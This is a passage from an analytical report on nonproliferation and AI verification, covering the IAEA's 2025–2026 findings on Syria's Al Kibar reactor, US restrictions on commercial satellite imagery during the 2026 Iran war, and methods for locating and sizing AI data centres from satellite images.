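Assad fell in December 2024. On 4 June 2025 Grossi met Syria's new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, who promised full cooperation. Grossi gave the Syrians the results of the 2024 samples. Samples from one of the three locations contained a significant number of natural uranium particles, some consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel. The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles. Inspectors returned to the location the next day to take more samples.

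This result shows how much Syria's earlier refusals had hampered the investigation. Landscaping and removing containers may have destroyed other evidence, but some particles were still there sixteen years after the agency's first request. If inspectors had wiped the same surfaces in 2008, they could probably have connected uranium processing with the case before the Board voted.

### The fuel behind the walls

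On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency to disclose another site, where it expected inspectors might find nuclear material. Grossi visited it during a trip on 17 and 18 August 2026. The site is outside Damascus, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* wrongly dates the inspections to August 2024, when Assad was still in power.

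Grossi told reporters that his team had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). The team found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, citing the news agency AFP, reports that there were 8,808 rods. That is a little over ten for each of the 843 fuel channels the IAEA estimated in 2011, although nobody has published how many rods a channel held.

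Uranium metal is so dense that all 73 tonnes, melted into one block, would take up less than 4 cubic metres. No satellite could have identified such a store inside a building, so somebody had to tell the agency where it was. Someone else may have known the location before Syria did.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), unnamed Israeli and American officials said their countries had been watching Site 99, where Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project. Israel had bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell, to keep people out. When the United States raised the subject with the new Syrian government, Syrian officials said they had not known the site held nuclear material. Later, Israel noticed movement there and suspected Syria of trying to reach the material. The United States asked Israel to hold back and brought in the IAEA.

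Site 99 is probably the site Grossi visited, but neither Syria nor the agency has confirmed this in the public accounts of the visit. Some of the details the officials gave were also wrong or incomplete. One said the material included yellowcake, and they expected the agency to remove it, but the inspectors reported uranium metal and Syria said the material would stay in the country. If the sites are the same, governments again knew about the most important location before the agency did, but this time they told the agency while the evidence was still intact.

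Inspectors returned to Al Kibar itself on 29 August to check on the excavation. The dig had uncovered cooling equipment, which the agency described as "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The find supported the 2011 analysis of the pumps and pipes.

### What the 2026 report settled

The agency sent its conclusions to member states on 1 September. According to Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, the agency confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the reactor's fuel domestically. The previous government should have declared the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store. The new government had now submitted the missing accounts and design information, and all the uranium was under the agency's seals or surveillance.

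The report is confidential, and press accounts differ on how certain its conclusion is. According to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, it confirmed only that the building was "very likely" a reactor, the same wording as in 2011. The EU told the Board that month that the agency had confirmed its previous assessment, which is compatible with both accounts. In practice little doubt remains, because Syria no longer denies that it was building a reactor and inspectors have counted fuel that would have had little other use.

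In 2011 the agency could not say what the three locations in the original tip were for. It later connected one with making fuel and the other two with storing construction materials. Syria had also intended to use one of the storage sites for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. The governments behind the tip had been right that the locations were connected to the reactor, although the agency could not have known this from their word alone.

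On 7 September Grossi said that the reactor had been "almost completed" and that its design was very efficient at producing material for weapons. He added that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). His caution is reasonable, because the technical evidence shows what the reactor could have made, not what the government planned to do with it. There are few innocent reasons to hide a reactor that generates no electricity, but the secrecy doesn't prove that the government had ordered a bomb.

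Two days later the Board adopted a resolution, without objection, that ended the non-compliance provisions of 2011. The resolution encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi to keep reporting, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear* (2026). Britain supported the resolution, but *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), its statement to the Board, says that the government still expects an account of where the material came from. Even if the fuel was made in Syria, the uranium or help in making it could have come from abroad.

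The agency's analysts were right in 2011, despite having had only one day at the site and an uncooperative government. They turned an accusation from Syria's enemies into a case the Board could act on, mainly by checking Syria's statements about its pumps and uranium. But they had not found the reactor during its six years of construction, and they could not identify the purposes of the other locations or find the fuel until they got access.

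That access still depends heavily on Syria's consent. The EU and Britain urged Syria to bring the Additional Protocol into force. Without it, a future Syrian government could again allow inspectors one visit as a favour and then refuse the next.

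## Government control over commercial satellite images

For seven weeks after the bombing of Al Kibar in 2007, the IAEA could find no commercial picture of the site, and nobody has established why. A much larger gap opened in 2026 because the US government asked satellite companies to hold back images of the war with Iran. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, stopped releasing new pictures of anywhere in Iran. The country was then the IAEA's most urgent case, and inspectors could not enter the bombed nuclear sites.

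An inspectorate that buys satellite images does not have to ask an intelligence service for them, but the supplier's home government can usually stop the sale.

### How a government can stop a sale

American companies such as Planet and Vantor, formerly Maxar, have supplied much of the world's commercial imagery for decades (Jassem, *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance*, 2026). American rules therefore matter most. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, an American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate an imaging satellite. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an investigation in the Columbia Journalism Review, the licensing system includes shutter control, the government's legal power to stop or limit the collection or sale of images by companies it licenses. Because a shutter-control order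 binds a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it is largely protected from challenges on grounds of press freedom.

In 2020 the government rewrote the licensing rules to sort satellites into three tiers according to what competitors sell. If foreign companies already offer substantially the same images, the satellite goes into the lowest tier, and its operator generally doesn't have to obey shutter-control orders. Operators must still obey them if only other American companies, or no other companies, offer comparable images. Any restriction must cover the "smallest area" for the "shortest period necessary". CJR reports that the government has never formally used the power. In 2026 it may have made a request instead of issuing an order partly because an order would have had to meet these conditions and might not have applied to every relevant satellite.

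A resolution cap lets a company sell an image but limits its detail. The best-known cap applies to Israel. Under the Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, American companies may not sell images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For years NOAA set the limit at 2 metres, so a 4.5-metre car was about two pixels long. In 2020 it lowered the limit to 0.4 metres, making the same car about 11 pixels long. By then, according to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, NOAA had acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries were selling sharper images than the old limit allowed. Until the change, an analyst using American suppliers could have seen a truck at an Iranian nuclear site much more clearly than one at Israel's Dimona site.

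Germany and Canada have their own systems. Germany's Satellite Data Security Act of 2007 requires sellers of high-grade images to check each order for sensitivity, based on the level of detail, the place shown, the customer and the speed of delivery. A sensitive order needs a federal permit. In Canada, the foreign and defence ministers can each order a licensed operator to interrupt or restrict its service. Puccioni and Ashdown note in *Raising standards*, an article for Jane's, that governments may also forbid sales to customers in countries under sanctions. Even if an inspectorate spread its orders across all three countries, it would still depend on their licensing authorities.

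A government can also buy the images itself so that nobody else gets them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available capacity over the country of Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph it in high resolution. The purchase required no shutter-control order, and it worked because, as KeepTrack explains, one satellite was almost the entire market. By 2019, Puccioni and Ashdown counted nearly 50 commercial high-resolution satellites, belonging to companies in eight countries, and nobody could easily buy up all their capacity. A rich government might still reserve one company's best satellites over a small area, which may be the only area an inspectorate is interested in.

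The simplest way for the government to restrict images is to ask the operator to withhold them. MigNews (2026), an Israeli site that summarised a New York Times investigation in Russian, reports that some operators earn up to 59% of their revenue from US defence and intelligence work. Such a company has a strong reason to agree to a request it could legally refuse. ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026), carrying a report by the news agency AFP, adds that licensed operators set up their own restriction procedures to avoid penalties. Voluntary restriction also benefits the government because no legal text limits the area or duration, and customers have no order to challenge.

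A state can also ask satellite companies to limit images of its own territory. In May 2024, CJR reports, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to do this, because it feared that Russia would use the images. Ukraine had a good reason, but a state that wanted to keep an inspectorate away from an undeclared site could make the same argument, especially during a war.

### From four days to no date at all

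The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, journalists were using commercial images to show damage at American bases and at a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 6 March Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. The following week it lengthened the hold to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases.

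A Planet spokesperson said at this stage that the change was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. The company had consulted experts inside and outside government about how to keep Iran from using its pictures to attack allied forces and civilians. It had taken a similar step during the war in Gaza, when it delayed images by 30 days but kept photographing the territory extensively, as Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) recounts.

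In early April Planet changed its explanation, writing to customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". Planet backdated the restriction to 9 March and expected it to last until the end of the conflict. Customers had normally received images within hours. Planet would now release them case by case, for urgent, "mission-critical" needs or in the public interest.

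Backdating the restriction also affected images that had probably already been released. Under the 14-day rule, those taken between 9 March and about 21 March should have reached customers by the time Planet sent its email. Anyone who had viewed them on Planet's website without saving a copy could lose them. In Gohd (2026), *It probably will start a precedent*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, said the restriction appeared to be the first on such a large region.

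Vantor said that during conflicts it may limit who can order new images or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces operate or that adversaries are targeting. It decides this "independently", without a mandate from any government. According to The Jerusalem Post, Vantor told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it. But Planet said in its email that the request had gone to all providers. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that the Pentagon would not say whether it had made a request.

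Both companies' accounts could be true, although either company may have described the request inaccurately. Vantor told Gohd that its controls were not a response to a "specific" request. According to MigNews, American intelligence officials had confirmed that they give companies guidance on sensitive areas. A company that already follows such guidance may not need a request when a war begins.

The two policies would also affect an inspectorate differently. Planet withheld images of a whole region from ordinary customers, so an inspectorate would need an exception. Vantor's controls depend on the place and the buyer. It told The Spokesman-Review that it would not delay images of Iran for the journalists in its news programme, but that it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. An international agency might have good access under such a policy if Vantor, whose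 business depends on the US government, trusted it as a customer.

### Was the restriction justified?

The military argument has some merit. A picture a few hours old can show where aircraft are parked or which radar is still working. MigNews reports that data from foreign satellites helped Iran hit American bases in the Gulf and kill people there. If that is true, some precautions seem justified when American companies sell similar data.

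CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US company. Iran had its own satellite imagery, which it released to publicise more than a hundred strikes, and several news outlets reported that it also received images from China. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued that a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem. He suspected that the government was more worried about embarrassing pictures of dead schoolgirls or American soldiers.

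Lair is right about aircraft and ships, which will have moved after two weeks. He is less clearly right about buildings, since an attacker can still use an old picture to see which ones it missed. That would justify withholding images of particular bases, but it is hard to see why it would justify withholding every image of Iran, including those of tunnel entrances at nuclear sites, which Iran can inspect for itself.

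Even a 14-day delay would matter to an inspectorate, because it would use up nearly half the month the IAEA allows between checks on highly enriched uranium. If a convoy left the tunnels at Isfahan on the first day of the month, analysts who relied on Planet would learn of it on the fifteenth. They could still use the picture as evidence, but it would be too late to follow the trucks.

### What Planet restored in July

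Planet reopened its archive in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Israel National News, citing the BBC, reported that the release contained roughly 250,000 high-resolution images taken from 9 March onwards. The BBC concentrated on the areas around Isfahan and Bushehr, which both have nuclear sites. Planet had therefore kept photographing Iran during the blackout, and analysts could reconstruct some of what they had missed, up to four months late.

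It is less clear what happened to new images. SatNews wrote as if the embargo had ended. A few days later, MigNews described continuing restrictions and listed gaps as far away as Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and an air base in California. In late August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) treated the limits as current. On 12 November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described "new pressures" on companies, with limits over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. At the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was restricting images at the American government's request, including images of Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December, the Israeli news site NEWSru again reported that companies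 were limiting access to images of the Middle East.

These reports corroborate each other less than their number suggests, because MigNews, Abdel-Ghani and NEWSru all relay the New York Times. The newspaper's November item was an opinion video, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026). In it, Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images, describes a blackout "for much of this year". None of the autumn reports gives a date for a new request. Abdel-Ghani's article includes an image of a Saudi airport that Planet took on 18 September, so at least some new images of the Gulf had reached the press.

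Planet probably released its backlog in July while some limits on new images continued or later returned. The timing fits either possibility. Planet reopened the archive less than three weeks after the American and Iranian presidents signed their memorandum, and President Trump declared the memorandum over a few days later. If Planet still tied its restriction to the end of the conflict, it then had a reason to reimpose the restriction. No published account shows that Planet did so on any particular date, or gives the length of the delay on new images in November.

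The US government may soon rely less on requests. According to Abdel-Ghani, the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. Such rules could make the limits stricter, but an inspectorate might find the limits easier to plan for if the government published the rules.

### Did the IAEA keep its access?

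The public record does not show whether the IAEA kept its access to Planet's or Vantor's images of Iran. None of the three has announced an exemption for the agency, and its reports on Iran refer to commercial satellite imagery without naming the supplier of each image.

The agency's analysts saw the damage at Khondab on 29 March, two days after Iran reported the attack, while Planet was holding back new images for 14 days. The agency must therefore have had an exception from Planet, a recent image from another company or help from a government. This suggests that the March restriction did not prevent the agency from seeing recent damage, but it does not show whether the agency could still do so in the months after April, when the restriction was tighter.

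An exception would have let Planet give the IAEA pictures that other customers could not buy, but Iran could then have said that the agency saw only what Washington allowed it to see. Even if the pictures were accurate, outsiders could not have bought an image of the same place from the same week to check them. The ability to make that check is a large part of the reason commercial imagery is more persuasive than a government's photographs.

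### Suppliers in several countries

Journalists tried this remedy in the spring of 2026. When they could no longer get Planet's images, they bought from European, South American and Asian operators, often through resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia. CJR reports that Europe's Airbus charged in the low hundreds of dollars for an image. At $300 each, the more than 2,800 images that the IAEA acquired in 2025 would cost about $840,000, which is small beside its safeguards budget of €152 million. The sharpest or most urgent images may cost more.

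In June, during a ceasefire, the BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* still documented damage at the bases and apparent repairs to tunnel entrances at missile sites. But no other company's fleet matches Planet's, which can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. An inspectorate that switches suppliers may get pictures of a tunnel as sharp as Planet's on Monday and Friday, but miss a truck that was there on Wednesday.

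Suppliers in several allied countries may also impose similar restrictions. Airbus would not discuss its policy on images of the region, saying only that it followed the relevant sanctions and export rules. If the United States asked European governments to restrain their companies, some would probably agree. An inspectorate therefore needs suppliers whose governments disagree, which in practice would include Chinese suppliers.

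In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying images to Iran. An inspectorate that bought from such a company could run into trouble with its bank or its American suppliers, and some members would suspect that the images had been altered. But if a Chinese and an American company both sell images showing the same new building, neither government can easily claim that the other fabricated the evidence.

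The Washington Post showed how an analyst can test images from an interested party. Its reporters wanted to count the damage that Iran had done to American bases, but they had no recent Planet images. They used the pictures Iran had published, laid them over older Planet images and compared both with free European ones. The Iranian pictures appeared genuine. From all the imagery, they counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites. They also found ten damaged structures in Planet's older images that were missing from Iran's release. Iran's pictures were useful, but they needed this check because Iran had an obvious motive to publicise its successes.

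### Contracts that guarantee access

An inspectorate could pay in advance for the right to direct a satellite over places it chooses, as Germany has done. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) describes an agreement that gives the German authorities dedicated high-resolution capacity and a data platform hosted in Europe. Planet calls Germany the first civil government to buy this service.

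Such a contract protects a customer from being outbid, as other customers were for images of Afghanistan in 2001. It gives less protection against the operator's own government. Planet needs an American licence wherever it stores its images, and a German contract does not override American law. The inspectorate might receive compensation after a cut-off, but it would still lack the images it needed to see what had happened at a tunnel entrance.

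Access through another state's contract is even more fragile. Ukraine had been using commercial images bought by the US government. When President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid to Ukraine in March 2025, the United States suspended this access too. Companies were still selling images, but Ukraine had been relying on the US government's account. A member state that offers to pay for an inspectorate's imagery should let the inspectorate sign the contract itself.

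The strongest guarantee would be a promise from the states that license satellite companies, written into the agreement the inspectorate enforces, to exempt its orders from shutter control and informal requests. In return, these states would most likely want the inspectorate to promise to keep wartime images confidential. That would address the fear that an enemy might use the images for targeting, because they would go to one secure customer in Vienna instead of being sold openly, though they could still leak. A government could also break its promise, but it would have to do so openly, in front of the other members, whereas in 2026 an informal request to the companies was enough.

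### Archives bought in advance

The old images that analysts compare with new ones are cheap to collect. Buying one image a month of each of 100 sites means 1,200 images a year, which would cost about $360,000 at $300 each.

The inspectorate has to keep its own copies of satellite images, because an archive that stays on a supplier's computers may vanish just when analysts need it. On 6 March 2026 a researcher found that images of the Iranian coast he had viewed the day before had disappeared from Planet's service, according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, which relays a report from The Economist. Vantor's policy also lets it limit purchases of historical images. The inspectorate's contract should therefore let it download its images and keep them after the subscription ends.

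The other weakness is that somebody has to choose the 100 sites. A monthly archive of Syria's known nuclear facilities in 2005 would not have included Al Kibar. An archive of any size also cannot show what happens after the supply of images stops.

### Public European satellites

Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, provides images from its Sentinel satellites for free. In 2026, Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, used Sentinel-1 radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, and Reuters used Sentinel images to find a suspected oil spill near Kharg Island that covered dozens of square kilometres.

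Both tasks suited images that cover large areas in little detail. Sentinel-2's sharpest images have a resolution of 10 metres, so a 10-metre truck fills about one pixel. An analyst could notice that a hillside had changed and perhaps that somebody had cleared a road, but could not count vehicles at a tunnel entrance. The free images are therefore best for deciding where to look, and for checking whether a sharper picture from a less trusted supplier shows the place and time the supplier claims.

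Public satellite programmes also depend on governments. CJR reports that the Trump administration has cut funding for the next mission of Landsat, the American programme, and told NASA to study whether companies could take it over. Europe may be more committed to free data, but an inspectorate that planned to use Copernicus for thirty years would need several European budgets to keep funding it.

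### A satellite of the inspectorate's own

In 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at a United Nations special session on disarmament. A UN group of experts studied the idea and reported in 1981. Under their plan, the agency would first interpret images supplied by states, then build ground stations to receive data from those states' satellites, and finally operate its own satellites. The experts thought the plan was feasible and estimated its annual cost at well under 1% of world arms spending, which could still have meant billions of dollars. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most to lose from an independent observer, did not support the proposal.

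The IAEA's imagery unit is close to the first stage of that plan, except that the agency buys most of its pictures. Nobody has built the third stage. Common Space, a non-profit organisation whose co-founder Bill Greer used to work at Maxar, wants to launch a satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists. It first has to find a base outside American control, raise the money and decide how to keep bad actors from using its images. MigNews reports that independent business consortia plan to launch their own satellites in 2028.

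This kind of independence would be expensive for an inspectorate. If a high-resolution satellite cost €100 million to build and launch and lasted seven years, it would cost about €14 million a year, or 9% of the safeguards budget mentioned above, not counting ground stations or engineers. The same money would buy tens of thousands of images at Airbus's prices. A single satellite might also take days to return to the same place, so the inspectorate would still need to buy images for the days in between.

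An inspectorate with its own satellite would still depend on governments to launch it, host its ground stations and permit the export of its camera. But these governments would have the most influence before the launch, and they could not remove pictures from the inspectorate's own archive.

The IAEA alone could hardly justify the expense of its own satellites while several rival countries sell good images. The case would be stronger if the world's suppliers merged or their governments jointly restricted them. Inspectorates could then share the cost, since the same camera can photograph enrichment plants and data centres.

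## Finding AI data centres in satellite images

A large AI data centre should be easier to spot by satellite than a secret reactor or uranium stored in a tunnel. Almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Public researchers have measured dozens of these sites using images that anyone can buy. In most cases, though, a company, a newspaper or a local official had already revealed roughly where the site was. A state hiding a data centre from an inspectorate would try to prevent such disclosures.

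### What stands around the building

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside it. The site also needs a substation, which lowers the voltage of power from the grid. In the United States the substation is typically an open grey lot full of boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

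The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts tell a data centre's equipment apart. Cooling towers have a few large fans, each several feet across, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Backup generators look like long pale boxes without fans. Gas turbines, which some sites use as their main power supply, have round exhaust stacks. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. An analyst can recognise most of this equipment in an image with 50-centimetre pixels, but needs pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to make out a chiller's fans.

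Satellite images show more about a data centre during construction than after it is finished. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to see from the foundations how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. An inspectorate that first looks at the site after completion needs earlier images to get this information.

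### Khazna's schedule and xAI's turbines

The Federation of American Scientists tried these methods on two sites whose locations were already public. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the company Khazna was building 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation compared Khazna's announcements with eight free images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The company had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but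 later moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

The study tested whether an analyst could identify the equipment of a working data centre, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The image showed three substations, and the local utility had already published the location and capacity of two. The third was about the same size as one rated at 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which matched the utility's plans. This was a modest success, because the estimate relied on a capacity figure the utility had supplied.

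The images of the gas turbines had more serious consequences. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken in the spring of 2025 from an aeroplane hired for the purpose showed 35. People complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines that xAI by then had approval to run. A satellite could probably have counted the 35 turbines too, which matters because few states would let an inspectorate fly over their data centres at will.

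### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI has applied similar methods to many more sites. Its work is not fully independent of the Memphis study, because the analyst who wrote that study also helped annotate Epoch AI's images.

According to Epoch AI, its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. If they know only the county, they search free satellite images of it. After reading in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Once they have found a site, they buy sharper images and look for documents. American local governments often publish air quality permits, which list the backup generators and their capacity. A government that wanted to hide a site would not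 publish such permits, so analysts would lose one of the best checks on the images.

Epoch AI's coverage of AI data centres has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, the share Koopmanschap and Barten cited. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database had 86 sites and 44% of the compute. On 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% chance that the true share lay between 30% and 78%. Epoch AI later listed 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. But only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, so open sources reveal much less about China than about the United States.

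### From fans to chips

The basic measure of a data centre's size is IT power, the electricity its servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI estimates it by counting the cooling units, multiplying by the heat each can remove, and dividing by an allowance for heat from other sources such as lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, based on the fan sizes and cooling capacities of hundreds of products, puts the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts of heat, or about 30 each. A permit supports this estimate. It lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts by standard conversions.

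For a company like Google, Epoch AI normally assumes that the whole site can draw at most 1.2 times its IT power, so the allowance for other heat should be between 1 and 1.2. The middle value, 1.1, gives an IT power of 191 megawatts. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or 137 to 268 megawatts here.

The number of chips depends on how much power each one needs. Google mostly uses its own chips, but Nvidia's can stand in for them here. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200, in its largest racks, at about 1,200. Epoch AI's method adds 74% for the rest of the server and other computing equipment, for a total of about 1.2 kilowatts per H100 and 2.1 per B200.

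| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 137 MW | 191 MW | 268 MW |
| Chips, if all are B200s | 65,000 | 92,000 | 128,000 |
| Chips, if all are H100s | 112,000 | 157,000 | 220,000 |

The same seven towers could therefore mean anywhere from 65,000 chips to more than three times as many. Even this range may be too narrow, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the first building on the site an IT power of only 79 megawatts, enough for about 38,000 B200s or 65,000 H100s. Google may have installed spare cooling for hot days, breakdowns or later expansion, or the two figures may describe different buildings. Either way, the number of cooling towers is a better guide to how many chips a building could hold than to how many it holds now.

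The stated error is also based on familiar designs. Epoch AI reports that its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find, but its researchers had adjusted the model using those same values. When they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. If a mistake had doubled the estimate for a smaller site, the result might have looked plausible.

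Other equipment can help catch such errors. At Huawei's site in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, the cooling equipment implied a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). Three of the buildings were running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. The chip types came from estimates of Huawei's sales, because no image could show them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the area.

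According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data centre or the power they use. They were too pessimistic about power but largely right about chips, which Epoch AI can estimate only by combining images with other kinds of records.

### Searching a whole country

Measuring a data centre is much easier than finding one when only its country is known. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. Epoch AI did find one in Mississippi, but a newspaper had already narrowed the search to a few counties at most.

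The inspectorate would have time to find a data centre while it was being built. At Horinger, Epoch AI saw land clearing in October 2023 and the first building in operation 20 months later, in June 2025. A large site is also visible in free images long before it opens. Khazna's planned footprint of 100,000 square metres would cover about 1,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. But the IAEA did not notice the construction at Al Kibar, although it had six years to do so.

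Software could in principle compare free images of an entire country every month and flag large new buildings with new power lines. The Federation of American Scientists describes automatic detection of data centres as still mostly conceptual. Developers would need many labelled images to train the software, and other industrial plants would cause false alarms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chips and data centres, but says that chip tracking would probably be more reliable and that secret data centres may be hard to detect. An inspectorate could still run a national search, but it would be unwise to make that its only protection against hidden sites.

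### Telling AI from everything else

After finding a data centre, an analyst must still work out what it is for. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports 62 data centre projects at various stages in the Horinger area alone. Some belong to banks or to China Mobile, a telephone company.

AI chips produce so much heat that their buildings usually need denser cooling than ordinary data centres. Huawei cleared three zones at Horinger at the same time. Epoch AI classified two as AI sites because of their cooling capacity and excluded the third. To tell whether a building is running, its researchers also look for coloured streaks from spinning fans, visible vapour from cooling towers, and employees' parked cars. These signs show that the building is cooling something, but it could be a cryptocurrency mine.

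Analysts who rely on the cooling test can miss or underestimate an AI data centre. Epoch AI says that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a new campus in Inner Mongolia that has no conventional central chiller plants, because its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. The campus still has to release the heat, but an analyst looking for rows of standard chillers might underestimate it.

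Thermal images may help. On 30 March 2026, SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal-imaging satellite with pixels about 3.5 metres wide, so a hall 100 metres long would span about 29 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the satellite could probably show warm roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves testing this to future research. Images taken at night and at weekends might distinguish a data centre, which runs all the time, from a factory that closes, but not from a chemical plant that also runs continuously.

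### Small, buried and shared sites

A state that expected satellite surveillance could spread its chips across several small data centres instead of building one large one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. At 1.2 to 2.1 kilowatts per chip, each group would need only 6 to 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because a smaller data centre may occupy an existing office or industrial building with few distinctive features. Twenty buildings with 5,000 chips each could hold 100,000 chips, although the links between them would make training less efficient.

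A data centre hidden underground must still release its heat. A 100-megawatt tunnel site could release it into a river, but would need about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second if the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. The pumps and pipes would be visible during construction, as they were for the 25-megawatt reactor at Al Kibar. A 6-megawatt underground site would need only about 0.14 cubic metres a second, which might look like an ordinary industrial supply.

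The simplest way to hide a data centre may be to build it beside a factory. An aluminium smelter can use hundreds of megawatts, so a 10-megawatt computer hall next door would barely change the size of the smelter's substation or the heat above its roof. To find the hall, an inspectorate would probably need a record of chip deliveries or information from somebody who had worked there.

### The workload for one country

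China is a demanding test case for a national survey. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the country had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023. Sharp images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million, close to the IAEA's annual safeguards budget in the pandemic year. An inspectorate would therefore have to search free images and buy sharp ones only for likely sites.

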